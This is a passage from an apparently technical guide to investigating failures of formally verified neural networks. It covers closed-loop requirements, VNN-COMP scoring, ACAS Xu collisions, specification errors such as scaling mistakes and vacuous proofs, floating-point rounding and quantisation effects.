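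Exact arithmetic is the right standard because most verifiers reason about ideal real numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) stress in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can bound the ideal output correctly while the deployed network's rounded output lies outside those bounds. The answer to question 3 would then be no, and the theorem would be true. A few proofs are about the code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) verifies networks written in C, including their rounding. To test such a proof, the investigator should reproduce the rounding instead of removing it.

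Question 4 needs a recording of the whole sequence. Suppose the environment model states that whenever the power is at most 1.5, the reading rises by at most 0.05 per step. If the heater starts at 0.5 or below, the reading can't pass 1 within ten steps. While it stays in [0, 1], N returns 1, so each step adds at most 0.05, and ten steps add at most 0.5. Now suppose the log contains these readings:

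0.50, 0.54, 0.58, 0.81, 0.85, 0.90, 0.94, 0.98, 1.03

The reading passes 1 on the eighth step, and an investigator who had only the last input would learn just that it was outside [0, 1]. But the reading rose by 0.23 on the third step, over four times what the model allows. The cause lies at that step, five steps before anyone could notice a problem. Perhaps someone moved the sensor or opened a valve. The network correctly returned 1 throughout those five steps.

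If every step had matched the model and the reading had still passed 1, the investigator would ask the first three questions about each run of the network. If the network had also matched the verified file at every step, the closed-loop proof would have to be invalid.

### Who has to prove a violation

The violations in the heater cases are clearly too large to be rounding errors. VNN-COMP has to deal with much smaller ones, and its rules are a useful model for an investigation. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one, so guessing raises its expected score only if its guesses are right more than about 94% of the time.

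The organisers usually don't know the true answer, so when tools disagree, they accept a claimed violation if and only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes the same rule. The organisers asked for both the input and the output of each counterexample, but some outputs were missing and others differed from those of ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running networks. They therefore discarded all the submitted outputs and recomputed them from the inputs, as they still do.

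Even a tool that finds a real violation may record it wrongly. In 2026, the organisers counted 955 incorrect results from Agate, ten times as many as from any other tool. Its developer partly blames a last-minute bug in the code that saved counterexamples. The penalties support this explanation. Agate received 46 on the aircraft networks, where the best tools found 47 counterexamples, and 17 on a set of engine-maintenance networks that had exactly 17 counterexamples. Agate was probably finding real counterexamples but saving them incorrectly. An investigator should test a counterexample by loading it from the saved file, since the copy in the tool's memory may be different.

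In a contest, it is fair to make whoever claims a failure prove it, because a program can save its own input and checking the claim takes one run. This would be unfair to a driver or a nurse who reports a failure and has no access to the exact input, so in an investigation the person with access to the system has to reconstruct it.

### Violations in the fifth decimal place

Earlier editions of the competition allowed for rounding by letting a counterexample miss the stated limits by a small fixed amount. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, and that two contradictory answers can both count as correct.

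For example, take the toy network N and the stricter property that N(x) is at most 1 for every x in [0, 1]. N returns exactly 1 on that range, so the property is true and a verifier can prove it. Suppose the rules allow an error of 10⁻⁴ in any limit. A second tool submits x = 1.00003, which is accepted because it is only 3 × 10⁻⁵ outside the precondition. The output is 1.00003, which is above 1, so the counterexample counts. But it refutes a different property from the one the verifier proved, because the tolerance extended the upper end of the input range to 1.0001.

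In 2025 the organisers scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The tolerance raised the number of incorrect results in the main track from 62 to 495. All 433 extra errors were "unsat" verdicts. Of these, 382 came from SobolBox, a tool that infers "unsat" from samples without proving it, and the other 51 came from four other tools. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) told the participants that the tolerance had changed only fifth and sixth place in the ranking. But the ranking doesn't matter to someone who relies on one of those 51 verdicts for a particular property.

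The 2026 rules treat inputs and outputs differently. The input must satisfy the precondition with no tolerance. The organisers then run the network on it with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 and sort the output into one of three classes.

| Input | Output of the reference execution | Class | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the precondition | Violates the postcondition | Correct | Full points, and grounds for penalising tools that reported a proof |
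| Inside the precondition | Violates it only with a tolerance of up to 10⁻⁴ | Correct with tolerance | Full points, but no grounds for penalising anyone |
| Inside the precondition | Doesn't violate it even with the tolerance | Incorrect | Penalty |
| Outside the precondition | Any | Incorrect | Penalty |

Under these rules, the tool that submitted 1.00003 would lose 150 points.

The result is different when the margin of 3 × 10⁻⁵ is on the output side. Suppose the property is that N(x) is below 1.00003 for every x in [0, 1], which is true. A tool that stores intermediate results as 16-bit numbers tries an x of about 0.30005. Rounding turns 1 − x from 0.69995 into 0.70020, so the tool computes an output of 1.00024 and reports a violation. The input satisfies the precondition. The reference execution returns 1, which does not violate the property but is less than 10⁻⁴ below the limit, so the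 claim is judged "correct with tolerance". This tool and another that proves the property both get full points.

So the 2026 rules can still reward two contradictory answers, and in this example they would reward any x between 0 and 1. But the correct proof can no longer lose points because of the false claim. That is a sensible compromise for a competition, but "correct with tolerance" doesn't establish that the property is false. Here the answer to question 3 is no, since exact arithmetic gives 1. The 16-bit program does exceed the limit, however, which matters a great deal if the heater runs the same program.

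If the reference execution had instead overshot the limit by 3 × 10⁻⁵, the claim would be plainly "correct", and a tool that had reported a proof would lose 150 points. That penalty might be undeserved, because the reference execution also rounds, and the exact output could still be within the limit. Ladner and colleagues accept that numerical details can change how such cases are classified. The organisers fix the software versions but run the check on the processor of whichever machine the team chose, so even the reference isn't quite the same for every team.

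An investigator with a borderline case can compute the exact output and search the surrounding inputs for a larger violation, which there is no time to do in a competition. The search is in line with Kaulen and colleagues' suggestion that researchers look for counterexamples that hold on any hardware. If the first failing input for N + S was 0.4000006, the output was only 0.1 over the limit, but moving to 0.400001 raises the excess to about 0.5, too much for single-precision rounding to explain. If the largest excess the search finds is in the fifth decimal place, the engineers need to decide whether an excess that small could harm the heater. If it could, they should prove a stricter limit that leaves room for rounding.

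## When the proved property is not the requirement

The heater runs at the same power in a cold room and a warm one, but its proof is valid, and a better verifier would give the same result. The problem is that nobody specified that the heater should turn down as the room warms up. Failures of this kind can be recognised because the bad behaviour doesn't violate the written property.

### Collisions that no single-step property rules out

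ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Researchers have used its 45 small neural networks as a benchmark for years. Its designers computed a large table of advisories, then trained the networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space. Each network has six layers of 50 units. The previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude (nine options) determine which network runs. That network receives the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means do nothing, or a left or right turn that is either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

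The engineers who designed the software also wrote properties for it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes property 3, which requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship (the aircraft carrying the system). This is an open-loop property because it concerns one run of one network. Verifiers are now good at checking such properties, but they can't establish that the aircraft stay apart, because that depends on a minute or more of advisories and on how the aircraft move between advisories.

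Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop. They made the system's task as easy as they could by assuming that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart. It counts as a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude.

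Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They rounded those positions, speeds and headings to a grid and ran the networks on the rounded values to find which earlier states would have led to the collision. They repeated this until no earlier state remained or they reached a permitted starting point. Rounding leaves a finite number of inputs to try, but it also changes the system, so they replayed the unsafe encounters on the original networks without rounding.

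The first real collisions usually turned up in less than a minute of computing. Four of the encounters they describe are:

| Encounter | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late turn | 140 | 1,113 | The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the ownship is too slow to get clear |
| Tail chase | 114 | 1,100 | The system turns the ownship back into the intruder's path |
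| Fast ownship | 964 | 1,198 | The system keeps advising right turns during the last few seconds, as the aircraft reach the same altitude |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | The advisory flips from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

In the tail chase, the intruder approaches from behind at about 750 miles per hour, while the ownship flies at about 78. The ownship has already cleared the intruder's path. Given their starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight. But when the intruder is 54,540 feet away, the system advises a weak right turn. It then advises a right turn every second for 54 seconds, which turns the ownship almost 90 degrees and takes it back into the intruder's path. The aircraft end up 254 feet apart.

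This doesn't violate property 3, because the intruder is never directly ahead. The collision comes from the whole sequence of advisories, although no single advisory is obviously wrong, since turning away from a fast aircraft behind you looks cautious.

The ideal assumptions strengthen this finding, since neither a sensor fault nor a slow pilot can explain the collisions. But the networks come from an early prototype, and the intruder in the tail chase flies at roughly the speed of sound. The fast-ownship case is also marginal, with a final separation of 498.5 feet, 1.5 feet inside the limit.

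People also have to decide what they require. Developers often evaluate collision-avoidance systems by simulating many encounters and comparing the number of near collisions with and without the system. As Bak and Tran point out, a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened. The tail chase may be acceptable if the requirement is fewer collisions overall, but it is a failure if the system must never cause one.

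### Random simulation and a restricted proof

Random simulation would have found some of these collisions but would probably have missed the more surprising ones. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million random encounters, 100 times, under the same ideal assumptions. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When they started at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million, so a single batch would have about a 93% chance of containing no collisions.

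Most of the collisions that simulation found involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. Across all 150 million level encounters, the slowest intruder in a collision flew at 927.6 feet per second, compared with 390.1 in the encounter that the backward search found. In the converging encounters, the fastest ownship to collide flew at 343 feet per second, compared with 964.1 in the backward search's encounter. An engineer who had only the simulations might have concluded that a reasonably fast ownship was safe.

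Bak and Tran did obtain a proof for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. But it applies to a version of the system that rounds positions to 250 feet, speeds to 50 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees before running the networks. Between the rounded values, the original networks may give different advice, so the proof doesn't show that the original system is safe at those speeds. To rely on the proof, one could build the rounding into the aircraft. Bak and Tran suggest this might be attractive for certification, although it usually makes control slightly worse.

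Even then, the proof would not show that the aircraft never come too close, because Bak and Tran check the separation only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, so they could enter and leave it between two checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

### Provably constant and wrong

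An open-loop property can differ from what users need even when a network makes each decision separately, as an image classifier does. Users want the correct class, but local robustness only guarantees the same class for every image within the certified radius. That class is correct for all of those images only if the network classifies the original image correctly and the true class doesn't change within the radius.

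Suppose that inputs are single numbers, the true class changes at 0.5, and a network classifies 0.3 correctly. A certified radius of 0.1 is harmless, but a radius of 0.4 means that the network gives the same answer at 0.6, where that answer is wrong, so the proof of robustness also proves that the network makes mistakes.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether this happens in practice on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For 87% of the test images, their network was proved to give the correct label under any change of up to 0.4 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then looked for changes within that limit that would make a person see a different digit. Their program took an image, found the most similar image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations,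 and altered the first to resemble the second. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a digit other than the original. The labels were reliable, since all the people agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered images and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. With changes of up to 0.4, 37% of the program's alterations and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded. With changes of up to 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%.

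The certified network gave the original label to 96% of the program's 100 images at the larger limit, as its proof would lead us to expect. It matched the people's labels on only 63% of those images, and on 12% of the handmade images. An ordinary test harness would have missed this failure, because it would have copied the original labels to the altered images and reported 96% accuracy.

Training for robustness can make this kind of error more common. Among the program's images that had become a different digit at the larger limit, an ordinary network agreed with the people on 51%, and Binary-ABS, a network designed to be robust, agreed on 8%. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, explains why with two extreme cases. A classifier that gives every image the same label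 is perfectly robust, but it is useless in the same way that N is useless as a thermostat. A classifier that first turns every pixel black or white is also highly robust, but that step can make an image that looks like a 1 identical to one that looks like a 4.

One objection is that 0.4 is a very large change and MNIST is a very simple task. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was then the only image task on which networks had become robust to changes of any substantial size. A certificate with a small radius may avoid the problem, but the size at which the problem starts depends on the image. They cite work in which a change of 16/255 per pixel made a cat look like a shower curtain, while a random change of the same size means nothing to a person. A better measure of distance is not an easy solution either, because they prove that building one that always places images of the same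 class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

A network can also have a valid certificate for an image it misclassifies. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered images by more than the certificates were meant to cover, while keeping them natural-looking. The networks mislabelled the altered images, and the certificates guaranteed that all nearby images would get the same wrong label. In many of the tests, the altered images had a larger average certified radius than the unaltered ones. Ghiasi and colleagues stress that the certificates were still technically correct, since a certified radius is evidence that the label is stable, not that it is right. This distinction matters most when the network is in use, because nobody then has the true label for comparison.

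### Units and scaling

People who have chosen the right property can still write it down incorrectly. One reason is that engineers think in units such as metres or degrees, but a network usually receives numbers that software has rescaled. A proof about the whole system uses the original units, while a proof about the network uses the rescaled numbers. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical method for connecting the two proofs.

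Their example is a car on a straight road six metres wide, in a crosswind. The car's sensor can be wrong by up to 0.25 metres. A network receives the current and previous readings of the distance from the centre line, x and y, and returns a change in sideways speed, c. Using a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, they showed that the car stays on the road if the wind doesn't change too quickly and the network has this property:

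|c + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25

But the network never receives metres. The software first converts the range from −4 to 4 into the range from 0 to 1, so that x becomes u = (x + 4)/8 and y becomes v = (y + 4)/8. In these numbers, the same property is:

|c + 16u − 8v − 4| < 1.25 whenever u and v lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625

An expert on roads would not recognise this as a statement about a car. Suppose an engineer converts the limits on the inputs but forgets to convert the formula, and proves |c + 2u − v| < 1.25 instead. A network that returns v − 2u easily satisfies this property, because the sum is always 0. If the car is at the edge of the road, with both readings at 3, then u and v are both 0.875 and the network returns −0.875. The correct property requires a value between −4.25 and −1.75, so despite its valid proof, the network corrects the car's course at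 only half the minimum strength.

According to Daggitt and colleagues, engineers usually write the specification separately for training, for the verifier and for the theorem prover, and judge informally that the versions mean the same thing. In their language, Vehicle, an engineer writes the property once, in metres, and a compiler produces all three versions. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) extends this approach to more than one theorem prover. The engineer still has to make sure that the specification uses the same scaling formula as the car's software.

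Like scaling, the way angles are encoded can make a network's inputs differ from the physical situation. ACAS Xu gives the intruder's direction as an angle from −180 to 180 degrees. When an intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship, the angle jumps by 360 degrees even if the intruder has moved only a few feet. In the slow-intruder encounter, the advisory flips at exactly this jump, and Bak and Tran think the jump probably caused the collision.

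### Proofs that cover no inputs

Suppose someone writing the heater's property swaps the two limits and writes 1 ≤ x ≤ 0. No number satisfies this, so no counterexample exists, and a verifier correctly reports "unsat". With the same precondition, a verifier could also prove that the heater's power is always below −5, or always above 100. A proof is vacuous if, as here, it would succeed whatever the network computed.

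Engineers who verify hardware and software have known about vacuous proofs for decades. *LASA* (2025), a study of chip verification, gives the example of the property "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which is true of any system that never receives a request. It also describes a standard test, which replaces one part of the property first with "true" and then with "false". If the verdict is the same both times, that part has no effect. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the first efficient method for finding vacuous proofs to 2001 and reports that commercial model checkers, which check designs against formal properties, now routinely look for them.

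Some requirements contain a part that never affects whether the requirement is met. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the example of a rule that, at some point within ten seconds, the speed must either exceed 100 or exceed 80 within a further ten seconds. A vehicle going faster than 100 is also going faster than 80, so the first half of the rule is redundant, and whoever wrote it probably meant something else.

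A precondition can also contain infinitely many points and still be almost useless. Suppose an engineer lets each pixel change by up to 8/255, or about 0.03, assuming brightness runs from 0 to 1, but the network expects whole numbers from 0 to 255. A change of 0.03 is then much less than one step, so the original is the only image in the precondition that a camera could produce. The proof is worth about as much as a single test, but the verifier will probably succeed quickly, and the engineer may take that as a good sign.

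### What the file format leaves open

For most benchmarks, researchers write the property in a format called VNN-LIB and keep the network in a separate ONNX file. The first version of VNN-LIB made mistakes easy because its files could be so long that people rarely read them. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics can fill a couple of thousand lines in the file, because each pixel needs its own limits.

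The author also has to negate the property by hand, because the file describes a counterexample. Suppose the property is that class 0 has the highest score of ten classes. A counterexample is an input for which class 1 scores at least as high as class 0, or class 2 does, and so on. If the author joins these nine conditions with "and" instead of "or", the verifier looks for an input for which all nine classes score at least as high as class 0. If it finds none, it has proved only that class 0 always beats at least one other class, which is a far weaker property and usually much easier to prove.

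Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, list four faults in the first version and describe how the new version addresses them:

| Fault in version 1.0 | Possible consequence | Change in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No formal grammar | Tools accept incompatible variants of the format | A formal grammar |
| One network with one input and one output | Authors have to merge networks into a new file, or prove something simpler | Several networks, or several runs of one network, in the same property |
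| No number types | The author can't state whether the proof should account for rounding | A declared type for every input and output |
| No formal definition of what a file means | Nobody can prove that a tool interprets it correctly | A mathematical definition, which the developers formalised in the theorem prover Agda |

The second fault affects the heater. "A warmer room gets less power" compares two runs of the same network, so it can't be written directly in a version 1.0 file, although a limit of 1.5 can. Version 2.0 lets the author declare two copies of N with different readings and compare their outputs. N would fail that property because its output never changes. The author can also choose a floating-point format, which requires the verifier to account for rounding, or the type "real", which lets it ignore rounding with the explicit caveat that the result may be unsound.

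Version 2.0 doesn't prevent all the mistakes described here. The author still has to negate the property, and a file with contradictory limits still counts as unsatisfiable. Tools match the declared inputs to the network's inputs by order, not name, so the author can swap two inputs of the same type and shape without causing an error. The meaning of a file also depends on ONNX, which has no formal definition. A working group began writing one for safety-related systems in 2024. Roy and colleagues report that the group has not announced a release date, and they recommend recording the version of both formats with every result. Adoption has been quick, though. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version 2.0 file, although tools fell back on version 1.0 for constructs they didn't support.

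### Checks that expose each error

Most of these mistakes are cheap to find, provided that someone looks for them before trusting the proof.

| Error | Check | Sign of the error |
|---|---|---|
| The property concerns one run but the requirement concerns a sequence | Simulate the closed loop, and search backwards from bad outcomes | A bad outcome although no run violates the property |
| The certified radius is too large | Alter images towards another class, within the radius, and ask people to label them | People see another class but the network's answer stays the same |
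| The certificate surrounds a wrong answer | Compare the label with an independent source | The two disagree |
| Wrong units or scaling | Convert the precondition back into physical units, and pass a known case through the deployed preprocessing | The limits make no physical sense, or the known case falls outside them |
| Empty precondition | Remove the postcondition from the file and ask the verifier for any input that fits | "Unsat" |
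| Wrong negation, or a reversed inequality | Run the file on a network built to violate the property | "Unsat" |

The check for units works best if someone who didn't write the property does it. For the car, that person would set both readings to 3 metres and confirm that the network receives 0.875. They would then use the formula in metres to work out that the correction must be between −4.25 and −1.75, and compare that range with what the property file allows at the same point. The engineer's faulty version allows −2.125 to 0.375, so a single point is enough to reveal the mistake.

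An extremely bad network may not suit the last check, because it may violate even the faulty version of the property. A classifier that always ranks class 0 last would produce a counterexample whether the author had written "and" or "or". A classifier that always ranks class 0 second is more useful because it violates only the correct version. If the verifier reports "unsat" for that classifier, either the file is wrong or the verifier has mishandled a correct file.

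## When the network that ran differs from the network that was verified

In one of the heater's failures, the log shows a reading of 0.5 and an output of 1.8, but the verified file returns 1 for the same reading. The property and the theorem are both correct, so the program that ran must have computed a different function. Running an old file would explain this, but two programs can also give different outputs with the same weights because they round differently.

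### Sums that depend on precision and order

Floating-point numbers store a fixed number of significant binary digits, 24 in single precision and 53 in double precision (64-bit numbers).

Just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216), single-precision numbers are two apart. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between two of them, and the usual rule rounds it down to 2²⁴. So (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision, while double precision gives the correct answer, 1.

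Double precision has the same problem at 2⁵³, where the order of the additions matters:

(1 + 1) + 2⁵³ = 2⁵³ + 2

(2⁵³ + 1) + 1 = 2⁵³

In the second line, the computer rounds away each 1 as it adds it. The two programs are equivalent in a real-arithmetic proof, because real addition gives the same total in any order.

Rounding can also change a decision when the numbers are of ordinary size. Suppose a network chooses between classes A and B in single precision, where the numbers just above 8 are 2⁻²⁰ (about 0.00000095) apart. B's score is 8 + 2⁻²⁰. A's score is 8 plus four contributions of 2⁻²¹, or 8 + 2⁻¹⁹, so A should win. But if the program starts from 8 and adds the contributions one by one, each is only half the spacing and is rounded away, so A's score stays at 8 and B wins. If the program adds the four contributions together first, A wins.

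Rounding can break even a property that looks obvious from the formula. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports that in single precision it returns 0.9375 for an input of 15 but about 0.93749994 for an input of about 15.000003.

Errors this small change a decision only when the network's top two scores are nearly tied, which is rare in ordinary use. But a proof covers every input in a region, and the region can extend up to the decision boundary.

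### Searching for failures at the boundary

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, deliberately looked for failures at the boundary of what a verifier could certify. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on networks that classify MNIST digits and small CIFAR-10 photographs. They dimmed a certified image until the verifier could only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find the altered image with the smallest margin, and made tiny random changes to that image until a real program misclassified it. The final image was still inside the region the verifier had declared safe.

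The researchers tried 32 images from each collection on five implementations of the same network in PyTorch, a machine learning framework. The implementations differed only in how they computed convolutions, the layers that apply one small pattern of weights across the whole image. The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, including 32 of 64 for Winograd convolution, which is fast but rounds less accurately, and 8 of 64 for a method based on matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. The researchers chose inputs at the boundary, so these figures aren't failure rates for ordinary images. The search also missed some cases because the verifier ran out of time.

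Jia and Rinard reject the obvious fix of verifying a slightly larger region than the one claimed (for example, verifying changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and claiming only 0.09999) because it guarantees nothing. If the scores hardly change near the edge of the region, enlarging it slightly adds almost no margin. Rounding error also depends on the size of the numbers inside the network, which the distance between two inputs doesn't limit.

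### Theoretical and practical soundness

Verifiers also round, so careful developers make them round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which ensures that the bounds always contain the exact output. Szász and colleagues call this theoretical soundness. A verifier is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce, whatever precision and order of operations it uses.

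In double-precision arithmetic, the sum of 1, 1 and 2⁵³ depends on the order of addition. A verifier that adds the ones first doesn't need to round, so its lower and upper bounds are both 2⁵³ + 2. A program that starts with 2⁵³ rounds away each 1 and returns 2⁵³, which is outside those bounds. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because its answer is already exact.

If the program always adds numbers in one known order, a verifier that uses the same order and precision and rounds its bounds outwards is practically sound. But the order often varies. Szász and colleagues prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find the lowest possible result. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

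Researchers tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and none was practically sound. The tests used networks deliberately built to behave differently in different computing environments. One classified 98.11% of the test images correctly on a graphics processor in batches of ten but only 0.11% one at a time. All ten configurations missed both a change of precision and the hardest change of order, though none of the eight environments the researchers tried produced that order. A "proved" verdict from these tools therefore doesn't cover every deployment, but the experiment can't show how often networks trained in the usual way would fail.

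### A formally verified certifier

A verifier with loose bounds does not certify borderline cases, which might protect it from rounding errors. CROWN, for example, certified 29 of Jia and Rinard's 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether loose bounds are enough protection.

He used a certifier that he had helped to write, which Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) describe in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. After finding faults in an earlier certifier, they proved this one's code correct with the program verifier Dafny and made it compute with exact fractions, so it doesn't round. But its specification describes a network that computes in real arithmetic, and they acknowledge that actual networks use floating point.

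The certifier relies on the margin, which is the winning class's score minus a competitor's. It calculates a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the margin can change as the input moves. If the input moves by a distance of at most ε, the margin falls by at most Lε, so the certifier accepts the input when

margin > Lε

for every competing class. If the margin is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so the class can't change. The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the pixels. The same L has to work for every input, so it usually overstates the change considerably.

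Murray searched for pairs of inputs that the network classified differently in single precision, although the certifier had guaranteed that they would get the same class. He calls these guarantees false certificates because they are false for the program that runs, even though they are true for the exact network. He searched models for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 in three ways:

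| Inputs searched | Models | Radius ε | False certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs close to the decision boundary | Naturally trained | About 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Found on all three; Murray stopped at 30 per model |
| Certified test images | Naturally trained | 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 | None found |
| Certified test images | Altered weights | 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 | 24, 204 and 370 |

Looseness is therefore not enough to make the certificates sound. But the radii in the first row are at least 70,000 times smaller than the standard radii in the other two, and no one needs a guarantee about changes that small. The radii depend on the number format, and in half precision (16-bit numbers) Murray found false certificates at radii of up to about 0.009.

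The second row matters most to someone investigating an ordinary failure. The search could have missed cases, but it suggests that single-precision rounding is an unlikely explanation when a naturally trained network fails well inside its certified radius.

The third row matters to anyone who accepts a network from a source they don't know. The altered MNIST model classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% for the original, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 images. At least 24 of those images (0.25%) received false certificates. The share was at least 2.5% for Fashion-MNIST and at least 7.9% for CIFAR-10. The alterations made rounding errors far larger but left the certifier's calculation almost unchanged, so the certifier couldn't distinguish these models from ordinary ones.

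### Including rounding in the certificate

A larger L can't solve the problem. However close two inputs are, rounding can make their outputs differ by a fixed amount, so no Lipschitz constant holds for the program that runs. Murray instead keeps L for the exact network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. The new check is

computed margin at x > Lε + E₁ + E₂

where E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original input x, and E₂ bounds it at every input within ε of x. The argument has three steps for any such input x′:

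1. The computed margin at x′ is at least the exact margin at x′ minus E₂.
2. The exact margin at x′ is at least the exact margin at x minus Lε.
3. The exact margin at x is at least the computed margin at x minus E₁.

Together, these show that if x passes the check, the computed margin at x′ is positive, so the program returns the same class. Suppose Lε is 1.5 and each rounding bound is 0.08. An input with a computed margin of 2 still gets a certificate, but one with a margin of 1.6 loses it, because the check now requires a margin above 1.66.

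The certifier computes the rounding bounds layer by layer. It multiplies the error bound from the previous layer by roughly the most that the current layer's weights can stretch a vector, then adds a bound on the new rounding error. This new error grows with the size of the numbers and with how many of them the layer adds up. The bound holds for any order of addition, so there is no need to find the worst one. It assumes standard rounding and doesn't cover operations that special hardware merges or rounds differently.

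The price is that some inputs lose their certificates. This table gives the percentage of test inputs that the certifier accepted in single precision:

| Model | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case rounding bounds | Bounds tightened by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS-1024 (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
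| EMNIST, 62 classes (handwritten characters) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and replaced some of the worst-case estimates with his measurements. An engineer can do this before deployment, when there is time to run every input twice.

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. The rounding bounds grow with the size of the input, but the permitted change stays small. A CIFAR-10 image contains many more numbers than an EMNIST image, and its total size is about 207 times the certified radius, compared with 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST model. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because that EMNIST model has the same architecture and loses only 1.16 percentage points.

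The new certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches and certified nothing on the altered models at the standard radii. It also certified nothing in half precision, where its bounds are too loose to be useful. Murray checked the theory with a theorem prover, but he only tested the Python program that applies it and did not prove the program correct.

Other ways of accounting for rounding are less practical so far. ERAN, an older verifier, has a single-precision mode that verified 90.46% of the MNIST images but at most 0.02% of the images for each of four other image models. Another option is to verify the network's C code directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tried eight general software verifiers on 912 problems, and on average they gave a correct verdict on 11% and an incorrect one on 3%.

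### Reduced-precision weights

Engineers often quantise a network before putting it on a small device, which means replacing its weights and intermediate values with low-precision integers, such as 8-bit ones. The device treats each integer as a multiple of a small step, such as 1/16, so a weight of 0.7 becomes 11/16, or 0.6875. The error of 0.0125 is about a million times larger than the error from storing 0.7 in single precision.

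A proof about the original network may not hold for the quantised one, and adding bits doesn't necessarily fix this. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, give the example of rounding 5/16 to different numbers of binary places. Suppose the property requires this value to be at most 0.35:

| Binary places kept | Value | At most 0.35? |
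|---|---|---|
| All | 0.3125 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.375 | No |
| 2 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.5 | No |

So a proof for the version with two places tells us nothing about the version with three, although the second is more precise.

Quantisation can also remove a fault. The network N + S breaks its limit of 1.5 because of a narrow spike that depends on the constants 0.4, 0.400001 and 0.400002. Rounded to eight binary places, all three become 0.3984375 and the spike disappears. A counterexample for the original network may therefore be harmless on the device.

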